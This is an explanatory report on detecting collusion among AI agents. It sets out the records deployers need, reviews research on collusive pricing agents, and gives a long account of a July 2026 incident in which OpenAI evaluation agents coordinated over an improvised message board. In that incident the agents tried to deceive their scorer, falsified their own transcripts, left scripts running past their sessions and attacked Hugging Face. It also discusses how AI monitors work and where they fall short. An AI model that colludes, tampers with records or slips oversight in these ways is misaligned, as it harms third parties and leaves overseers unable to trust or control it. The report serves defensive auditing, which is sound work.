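# What deployers must record to detect collusion among AI agents

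## What an audit of agent coordination has to establish

An AI agent is a running instance of an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as searching the web, running code, sending messages or placing orders. One model can run as thousands of agents at the same time. The deployer is the organisation that runs agents for its own purposes, and the provider is the organisation that trains the model or serves it to deployers. For example, a retailer whose agents negotiate with suppliers is a deployer, and the AI company behind the model is its provider. Sometimes one company is both, for instance when it tests its own model.

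Agents that work side by side can influence one another by exchanging messages, editing the same files or reading each other's prices. An audit of agent coordination examines, after the event, whether they did so and what resulted. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which means watching activity for red flags, from auditing, which is the deeper examination that follows a flag and must produce documented evidence.

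An audit has to examine agents together, because agents that are harmless alone can do damage in combination. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of moving left. Each model followed its own rule correctly, but when they shared a road in simulation, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Agents can also do harm by cooperating too much. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017 onwards. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, at drivers' expense.

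### Coordination and collusion

Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, with or without permission. Most coordination is welcome, since deployers run teams of agents so that the agents will divide the work. Collusion is coordination that serves an aim the deployer did not intend and would reject.

Others define collusion differently. Hammond and colleagues concede that the word has no universal definition, and the main dispute is over secrecy. In their account, collusion generally means secretive cooperation that harms somebody else, often in breach of a law or rule. In *COLOSSEUM*, a framework for auditing groups of agents, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) emphasize a hidden aim, where some members of a cooperating group steer it away from its designer's objective and towards one the designer cannot see.

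Other definitions require much less. The Nightingale Collective is a group of investigators who found thousands of agents using a small German wiki as a message board. It counted agents as colluding if they cooperated to gain an advantage on their task "in a way their developers did not ..." (Murtuza, 2026, *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion* page defines collusion as "undesired cooperation". Economists who study pricing software often look only at the outcome. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without any human designing them to collude.

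*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) also defines collusion mathematically, by comparing two ways a group of agents might behave, π and π′. U measures how well an agent does by its own goals. π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if U(π′) > U(π) for each of at least two colluders and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Neither definition requires secrecy or a broken rule. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats an agent's acceptance of a secret, unfair tool as collusive because of the advantage it brings, although using the tool breaks no rule of the game.

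Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that nobody knows whether language models have stable goals from which to calculate U. They argue that what matters is harm, as judged by the system's operator. They also object that the formula leaves out communication, without which they consider agents to be merely coordinating, not colluding. They define collusion by three conditions: the agents communicated, they took harmful actions, and they would not have taken those actions without the communication.

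Secrecy is a poor requirement for an audit to set before it calls coordination collusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to look for ways to fool their automated scorer. It found that when the agents wrote about doctoring their own records, their reasoning concerned the scorer and not humans. Most people would still call this collusion. The LessWrong essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* goes further and argues that wanted and unwanted cooperation draw on the same skills and have much the same structure, so only our preferences separate them. One commenter disagrees and defines collusion as a secret agreement, which at least gives an investigator something definite to look for. Secrecy is better treated as evidence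 about the aim, because an agent that hides a message has probably recognized that somebody would object to it.

An auditor cannot apply a definition of collusion based on what the deployer would reject unless the deployer has recorded beforehand which cooperation it permits. A finding of collusion under this definition is also not a finding under competition law. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) avoid the word "collusion" in *How language model agents reshape price competition* because of its legal meaning, even though their agents kept prices well above the competitive level.

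### Four questions

An audit has to establish whether agents were in contact, which agents were involved, whether the contact changed what they did, and what aim it served.

Rose and colleagues count more than direct messages as contact between agents. They include communication through intermediaries and observation of another agent's past actions, and pricing agents may need only the latter. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had simulated sellers set prices over 300 rounds, showing each seller its own last price, its competitors' last prices and its profit so far. Several models held prices above the competitive level even though the sellers could not write to each other. A message log, which records what agents sent to one another with sender, recipient and time, would have been empty. In the wiki case, by contrast, Murtuza counted 4,320 page revisions in which agents relayed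 information to each other, but an aggregate test of who edited the same pages at about the same time found that agents mostly followed their own earlier edits. An auditor with only that statistic might have concluded that each agent was working alone.

An audit has to establish which running instance of an agent wrote each message. The name in a message proves little about this, and the agents on the wiki posted under more than 3,700 names. Idowu and colleagues add that anyone can easily copy, modify or restart an agent, so it can be unclear whether today's agent is the one that misbehaved yesterday. An audit therefore needs an agent identifier, a unique name that the infrastructure gives to each running instance and that the agent cannot choose.

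An audit has to establish both whether agents were in contact and whether the contact changed anything. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned in writing to collude and then often chose ordinary, cooperative actions, which they call "collusion on paper". An auditor needs records of both messages and actions, because reading only the messages would overstate the damage and looking only at the actions would miss the attempt.

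The agents' aim is the hardest thing to establish, partly because it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an agent in the traditional sense, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) observes. An auditor can still ask which goal the coordinated actions advanced and whether the agents stated one, as they sometimes do. The same work cites an Andon Labs test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". Such remarks appear in a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

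Finding no stated coordination in the agents' records proves much less than finding it. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Lee and Park compared the reasons that nine models gave for their prices with the patterns in those prices, and found that the accuracy of a model's reasons was a poor predictor of how collusive it was. GPT-5, one of the most accurate, still priced above the competitive level.

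### One price rise, four explanations

A hypothetical example shows why all four questions are necessary. Suppose a company runs 500 purchasing and selling agents, which trade with outside firms and with one another. In one week, the prices they agree on rise by 6%, though nobody at the company ordered the increase. There are at least four possible explanations.

The agents may have reacted alike to the same input. All 500 run on one model, and on Monday morning they all read the same report of a steel shortage. Each may have decided independently to raise prices. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause can produce correlated decisions, as communication can, and copies of one model reading the same news share almost everything that could affect their decisions. A change of settings could also be a common cause. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that read a raw history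 including their rivals' prices, and named a single price each period, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that read summaries of their own profits, and only periodically set out a range of prices with probabilities, moved towards the competitive level. An engineer who changed what the 500 agents saw on Monday might therefore have raised prices without changing the model.

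Permitted cooperation would look much the same as collusion. Suppose a company gave its selling agents a shared price sheet and told them to keep their quotes consistent. If one agent raised a quote for a good reason, the others would raise theirs too, as instructed.

Agents may also cooperate in ways that nobody permitted but that their assigned task explains. The selling agents, instructed to improve margins, begin to record the highest price each customer has accepted in a shared folder. The company provided the folder for product photographs, so it has become an unsanctioned channel, meaning a shared system that agents use to communicate although nobody provided it for that purpose. OpenAI's agents, many of which had received impossible tasks by mistake, also belong in this category. Whether such cases count as collusion depends on the definition. The Nightingale Collective's wording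 covers the folder, while a test of secrecy or hidden aims probably does not. If the test is what the deployer wants, the answer depends on whether the company objects to the higher margins or only to how its agents obtained them. Fooling a scorer is easier to classify, since no deployer wants that.

The remaining possibility is that the agents cooperate for an aim that the task does not explain. The purchasing agents are instructed to buy cheaply, but they agree to overpay the selling agents so that the selling agents meet their targets. The purchasing agents therefore do their own job worse. This is the clearest case of collusion, and it gives the company the strongest reason to stop using the agents until it understands what happened.

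The 6% figure is consistent with all of these explanations. It is also not enough to determine how many agents took part. If each handles an equal share of the trade, all 500 could have raised prices by 6%, or 50 could have raised them by 60% while the other 450 changed nothing. Breaking the figure down by agent and by day would show which agents raised prices but not why, since a steel shortage and a shared folder can both raise prices on the same morning. Knowing that the agents ran on different models would not help much either, because *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing models does not in itself reduce collusion. The explanations can also combine. If the shortage alone would have raised prices by 4%, the folder accounts for only the other two percentage points, and the auditor has to separate the two effects.

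### Observing and intervening

Auditors can observe a system by reading the records of what it did, or intervene by changing one thing and seeing what happens differently. The distinction matters most when they want to know whether contact between agents changed their behaviour, because a record shows what followed a message but not what would have happened without it.

Statistical tests can only partly close the gap. Lee and Park use Granger causality, a standard method that tests whether one seller's past prices improve a forecast of another's. It supports a conclusion about influence only if no unobserved common cause drives both series. That assumption is reasonable in their simulation because costs are fixed, demand has no hidden shocks, and the researchers log everything each agent sees. The invented company cannot be sure it holds, because its agents read news and supplier emails and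 respond to markets that nobody at the company controls.

Experimenters can test directly whether communication contributes to collusion by adding or removing a channel between agents. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) compared simulated auctions with and without a message channel between the sellers. With the channel, sellers asked for prices above the competitive level throughout, and their prices grew more alike. Without it, they stopped asking for such prices after the first ten rounds. Because the experimenters controlled the channel, the difference is good evidence that it affected the sellers' behavior. The sellers who could talk also made less total profit over the 30 rounds, so a definition of collusion that requires colluders to gain would have excluded them. Nakamura and colleagues added a secret channel to groups of agents instructed only to cooperate,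 and most of the models they tested then showed some tendency to collude.

For the 500 agents, the matching step is a counterfactual run, which repeats the same task with one thing changed. The company could replay the week without the shared folder. The resulting prices would give a baseline, the behaviour to expect without collusion. If prices rise by 6% again, the folder probably did not cause the increase. However, the replay is a reconstruction, and customers and suppliers may not respond as they did the first time. Often no replay is possible. For that reason, Rose and colleagues drop their causal condition and require only that communication correlate with harmful action. A deployer who cannot run a replay can still report a correlation but should label it as one.

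The table matches each question to the records that help answer it. A transcript is the record of one agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. A model version is the exact weights an agent was running on, together with its prompt, tools and settings.

| Question | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Were the agents in contact? | Message logs; access logs for every shared system the agents could read or write, including price feeds |
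| Which agents were they? | Agent identifiers, each linked to a model version |
| Did the contact change what they did? | Transcripts from before and after the contact; counterfactual runs and the baseline they give |
| What aim did it serve? | Task instructions; the deployer's written rules on permitted cooperation; message contents; reasoning traces |

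## What investigators could reconstruct after the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an attack without authorization. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their work shows in unusual detail how much an audit of agent coordination can establish and what it requires.

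The agents were running in ExploitGym, an internal OpenAI evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports later tests in which the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents would attack infrastructure. OpenAI was also the provider as well as the deployer, so it could read the agents' reasoning traces, which many deployers cannot do.

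OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each had to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents could install software from a shared internal package repository, and on 8 July some of them found that they could also leave text there for others to read. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through this unsanctioned channel, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got in with login details that users had exposed online and with previously unknown software flaws, and then copied private data.

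The agents had less reason to attack than they thought. Within hours of finding one another, they worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags on the first day and passed.

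### What the investigators had and lacked

Two of the investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, could redact what they published, and let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment. They acknowledge that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced their drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

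| Record | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of them fragments of files | Messages sent through other channels, and an earlier board that OpenAI cleared on 6 July |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with full reasoning traces | Stretches lost when an agent's virtual machine reset, and the ends of some transcripts |
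| Times | The approximate start and end of each transcript | Times for single actions |
| Models | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol | Access to the research model behind most of the attack |

The missing times mattered because a message can only have influenced actions that came after it. The investigators estimated them by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a web server's reply. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the tests came mostly from stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI could look up exact times and did so for 20 actions as a check, but said that doing so for all of them would take too much time and computing power.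 Deployers can avoid this problem by recording the time of each action as it happens.

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. This was sensible containment, but it limited the investigators to observational evidence, because they could not repeat a task without the message board to see what the same model did alone.

Investigators could not determine why many of the agents stopped. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them. With an infrastructure log of what stopped each agent and when, they could have confirmed this or ruled it out. The log would also have helped to explain why the attack faded before Hugging Face cut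 off access on 13 July.

Investigators can also use records kept by the victims. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, the first from the early hours of 9 July. Similarly, the outside firms that traded with the invented company's agents would have their own copies of the negotiations, which an auditor could request.

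Despite these gaps, the records clearly establish that the agents were in contact, and they are good evidence that the contact changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% once one agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face worked. Transcripts show agents reading such posts and dropping other work to take part.

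The agents' aim was harder to establish. An AI analyst tagged the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hours. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or transcripts of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Most agents had several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the tags closely. When the analyst had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. OpenAI's technical report nonetheless describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Both accounts draw on reasoning traces from the same incident, but they differ on whether the agents were mainly stealing answers or trying to deceive their examiner, which a deployer might well consider more serious.

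### A minority of the activity

Completeness is the share of relevant activity that the records contain. The investigators could not assume their records were complete, because at first OpenAI selected the transcripts they saw. They began with about 80 and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search can miss agents that supplied tools or gave orders without accessing those systems themselves.

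Before their second visit, the investigators proposed collecting a wider set of data. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time, and the two sides agreed to continue with the data they had and state the limitation. During the visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages to their senders and found that the 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI then repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at 25% to 30%. After the check, OpenAI assembled a better set of data and invited the investigators back.

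Under a much simpler rule, the new set included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location in the repository, 1,196 in all. Together, the new and earlier sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. The agents in them had written well over 95% of the board's messages, but the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the board because of resets and missing endings.

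The extra transcripts changed the findings considerably. The investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They had previously taken it for a stage in a group project. They could also now follow a project from one agent to the next, whereas before they had been unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. Some agents, they discovered, had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The investigators made these findings in the last two of their six days on site, and they never repeated some of their earlier analyses on the full set of transcripts.

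An auditor should therefore pull the transcripts of every agent that used the channel, not only those that did the damage. In the invented company, that means every agent that opened the shared folder. Pulling only the transcripts of the agents whose prices rose most would miss an agent that just kept the folder tidy, or one that suggested the idea and then stopped trading.

### AI agents as analysts

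Three people could not have read the 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading. The agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to alert a human, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

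That is roughly $300 per transcript, including the work on the smaller sets. At the same rate, the invented company would pay about $150,000 to examine its 500 agents, though a week of price negotiations would probably produce much shorter transcripts. The bill excludes the time of the three investigators and of the OpenAI researchers, at least nine, who answered questions. Four weeks passed between the first visit and publication.

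The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcript entries. Results also depended heavily on how strictly an analyst interpreted its instructions. One search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%.

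The AI analysts also made errors of judgement. One agent in the attack used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it a temporary diagnostic. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

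GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. An auditor can reduce this risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from a different provider and having people read a random sample, including some that neither model flagged. This would show how often the models and the human readers disagree, though the results would still be uncertain.

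Some models may refuse to analyse attack logs. Hugging Face tried two of Anthropic's models on its own logs, and both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware. The company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. METR and Redwood's investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters for cyberattacks. Deployers would benefit from checking before an incident whether their chosen model will analyse such records.

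### Signals before the attack

OpenAI had evidence that the agents were communicating weeks before the attack. Agents first used the repository to leave notes for one another during training runs in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using such a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but training continued.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's internal research network. OpenAI reports that its responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

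Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents disabled the repository. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and built a replacement, which as a side effect cleared the message board. They treated the episode as a security problem, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed or understand its significance, although other responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. By 8 July, agents were posting messages in the rebuilt repository.

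The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving login credentials inside OpenAI. Investigators there found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, nine days after the first intrusion. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the address of OpenAI's repository in its own records.

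The data existed throughout, but the automated alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July concerned a network scan, an outage and odd use of credentials, so none of them was designed to detect agents talking to one another. People saw the communication in May and June, but the information did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the runs. More logging alone would not have solved this, because OpenAI also needed someone whose job was to look for unsanctioned communication and a rule for what to do when they found it.

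OpenAI's technical report says that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says that they "should have". Neither document explains why the staff on call let the June evaluation continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning and almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. The lack of employee reasoning matters more here, because METR and Redwood's remit did not cover OpenAI's response, and OpenAI's own account of it is the only one available. A deployer's records should include who saw each alert, what they concluded and why.

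### Would a monitor have caught it?

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the reasoning traces of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations from which the attack came. It now requires these monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims its current system would have paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face.

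Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's expanded system, which first looks for warning patterns in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach.

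In this retrospective test, OpenAI ran its own monitor on an incident it already understood. The result is reasonable evidence that the transcripts contained recognizable warning signs, but weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI used hindsight to improve its ability to find this kind of behaviour, at least for its review of past runs. The published claim also omits the false-alarm rate, which matters because staff will soon ignore a monitor that pages them constantly.

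The alert also might not have come early enough to prevent coordination. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first posted in the rebuilt repository about 60 hours before the breach, so an alert 30 hours before it could have come after they had exchanged messages for more than a day. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody did so effectively. The new 30-minute rule addresses this weakness, but replaying old transcripts cannot test how staff would respond.

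A live case from September is better evidence on that point. According to Business Today, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, that case involved a single model rather than several agents coordinating. Monitoring coverage was also limited. METR estimated in October that 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

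### How far the task explains the coordination

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If the 93% counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

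Difficulty therefore explains much of which agents ended up on the board. An agent with an impossible task searched widely for another way to pass, and the package repository was one of the few things it could reach. Some of the effect may be due to time, because an agent that cannot solve its task keeps working after others have finished and has longer to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. The 93% figure does not distinguish the effect of having an impossible task from the effect of having more time to look around.

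A task that no model had solved was also not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. One possible explanation is that models sometimes obtained the correct flag another way and OpenAI counted the task as solved.

The agents' instructions may also have played a part. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail, which helps to explain why they worried so much about the scorer. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so readers cannot judge how strongly its wording pushed agents to succeed by any means.

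Training explains the agents' cooperation better than the difficulty of the task does. A hard task does not explain why many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, or why some sacrificed their own chances in risky experiments that might help the rest. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they generalized from this to improvised channels. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during training. OpenAI says training reinforced the use of improvised channels. Still, the circumstances did not force every agent to take part, since a few read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join in.

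To measure how much the task contributed, the investigators would have needed transcripts from agents that did not interact with the board. Their main set came from a search for agents that had interacted with it, so it left out any agent that received an impossible task and gave up without doing so. The investigators therefore could not use the set to calculate what share of agents with impossible tasks turned to the board. The invented company would have the same problem if it kept only the transcripts of agents that used the shared folder. If all those agents had profit targets they could not meet, the targets might look like the cause even if many other agents with the same targets never opened the folder.

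## Recording messages between agents

The investigators at OpenAI could read the agents' message board because the agents had written it into a cache that kept its entries. That was partly luck, since nobody had designed the cache to record messages. A deployer that wants a dependable message log has to find out where its agents can write to one another and record what they write there.

### An inventory of channels

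A channel is any place where one agent can leave something that another can read. An official messaging tool is the easiest channel to record because the deployer controls it. With OpenAI's tool, for example, an agent can launch helpers, delegate work to them and exchange information.

Agents can also use ordinary storage to communicate. OpenAI found that during training, agents often first wrote notes in shared systems to aid their own memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents came across the notes and sometimes inferred that they could use the system to collaborate. One note from 12 May read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

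An inventory has to cover the places in each system that can hold text. OpenAI's agents put their notes in files in May and in directory names in July, so a recorder that checked only file contents would have missed the July notes. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also wrote in the property fields of cache entries and requested made-up pages on a software-hosting site, leaving the page names in the cache for others to read. Some agents bypassed the package repository and shared files through an outside service or through datasets on Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

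| Channel | Where a message can sit | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Official messaging tool | Message text and attachments | Every message sent and every delivery |
| Shared files and memory | File contents; names of files and folders | Writes and reads, with the version each reader received |
| Tickets | Descriptions, comments, labels | Every edit, since the current text may hide an earlier one |
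| Code repositories | Commit messages, branch names, comments in code | Uploads, downloads and deletions |
| Caches and package stores | Entry names, property fields, requested addresses | All requests, including those for things that do not exist |
| Outside websites | Posts, page names, uploaded datasets | The agent's own requests and the replies, because the site's logs belong to somebody else |

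A deployer can draft its inventory by checking the permissions it has granted for systems where one agent can write and another can read. It can test each entry by having one agent leave a marked note and a second agent fetch it, then checking the log for both events. The invented company would list its negotiation tool, price sheet, product photo folder and email. It should also list the delivery-instructions box on a purchase order, where a purchasing agent could leave a note for a selling agent.

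The first draft of a plan for recording messages between agents will probably miss something. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts search the transcripts for communication outside the main board, but the analysts missed the property fields. A separate search for agents trying to delete messages found those fields.

### Recording at the channel or at the agent

A deployer can record messages at the channel, by having the system that carries them log each write and read. It can also record them at each agent, by keeping a transcript of what the agent sent and received.

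Recording messages at the channel covers every agent that used it, including agents whose transcripts are missing. It also shows which messages arrived. When Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the messages from transcripts alone, they counted about 110,000, but the board held little more than 70,000 messages and files. They think most of the excess came from messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because the text was too long.

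But a channel's log often doesn't show clearly which agents used the channel. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a login for the package repository, so account names in an access log could not have distinguished one agent from another. Parts of the cache were later readable without a login. A channel's log also omits the agent's reasons, and a deployer cannot log a channel it does not know about.

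Recording at the agent solves much of this, because a transcript covers every system the agent uses, whether or not anyone listed it. But transcripts can have gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that machine resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Another left a script running that posted to the board whenever a file-archiving program started, and the script posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

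Transcripts can also be wrong. The OpenAI agents developed a way to falsify the results of their own commands, and the investigators found at least 96 successful cases. In the early version, an agent started a background program that watched for a trigger word and inserted invented text into the result of any command containing it. The transcript recorded the invented text as the command's result. Later versions suppressed the real result or stopped the command from running. When one agent tested the method on a command that should have created a file, the transcript contained a plausible result, but the file did not exist. If the file had belonged in a shared folder, the folder's own log would have exposed the mismatch.

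Where they can, deployers should record messages both in agents' transcripts and in the channels that carry them, and give each message an identifier that appears in both records. A deployer that has to start with one should usually choose transcripts, because they cover channels that nobody thought of. The exception is contact with other organisations' agents. The invented company has no transcripts from the outside firms it trades with, so its record of the negotiation channel is its only record of their side.

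### The fields of one record

The table shows one record from the invented company's log. A selling agent has left a note in the folder meant for product photographs.

| Field | Invented example | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | M-20418 | The link between this note, its replies and its readers |
| Sender | Selling agent 117 | Which agent to examine |
| Recipient | None named; the folder is open to all selling agents | Whether the sender was addressing one agent or all of them |
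| Time | Monday, 09:14:07 UTC | Whether the note came before or after prices rose |
| Channel | Photograph folder, in a file name | Whether the company had permitted communication there |
| Task | Renew the contract with customer 88 | Whether the sender's own work called for the note |
| Parent message | M-20391, a question from selling agent 42 | Who started the exchange |
| Content, or its hash | "Customer 88 accepted 412. Quote no lower." | Whether the note is a minimum price or a photo caption |
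| Readers | Agent 42 at 09:15:30; agent 203 at 11:02:10 | Whether the note could have influenced anybody |

Suppose agent 42 raised its quote at 09:20 and agent 203 raised its own at 10:30. Both increases came after the note was written, but agent 203 had not yet read it, so something else must explain its increase, perhaps another message or the steel shortage. An auditor who knew only when the note was written would have counted both agents as following it.

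Investigators can sometimes infer a missing field from a message's text, but this takes time and can miss messages. The OpenAI message board had no field for recipients, so Wijk and colleagues wrote a rule that looked for typical reply formats containing "to" or "from". It identified 24,778 of about 63,000 messages as addressed to particular agents, but they suspect the true number is much higher. They began a better method based on known agent names but ran out of time.

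Recording parent messages and tasks matters because agents write tersely to one another. The investigators found the board's messages hard to understand without knowing what the writer and reader had been doing. The first message on the main board asked for ideas about a bug with "no consumer", which meant no other part of the program used the bug's output. An outsider would probably not have guessed that. Other agents seemed to understand such messages at once, possibly because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

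A record also needs to show which entries belong together. Of the 1.2 million entries copied from OpenAI's board, about 87% were fragments of 5,855 files that agents had split up to fit. Anyone counting entries would have badly overestimated how much the agents talked. The investigators could fully decode 4,489 of the files. Deployers can spare an auditor the work of reassembling files by recording which file each fragment belongs to and its place in the sequence.

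### Who read the message

An unread message can't have influenced any agent except perhaps its sender. On 9 July, one OpenAI agent set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but no agent ever posted there. A log that recorded only writes would include the announcement but no sign that it had failed.

The exception for senders can matter. Another agent proposed a risky step to the board, said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, and did so after about 40 seconds without a reply. Read events, which record when a particular agent retrieved a particular message, would show whether the other agents saw the proposal and let it pass or never saw it, and an auditor would judge the two cases very differently.

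Agents can also read a message long after its writer has stopped running. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the cache. They used these to regain administrator access to the package repository. A deployer that stopped logging cache reads when the first evaluation ended would have missed the link between the two groups.

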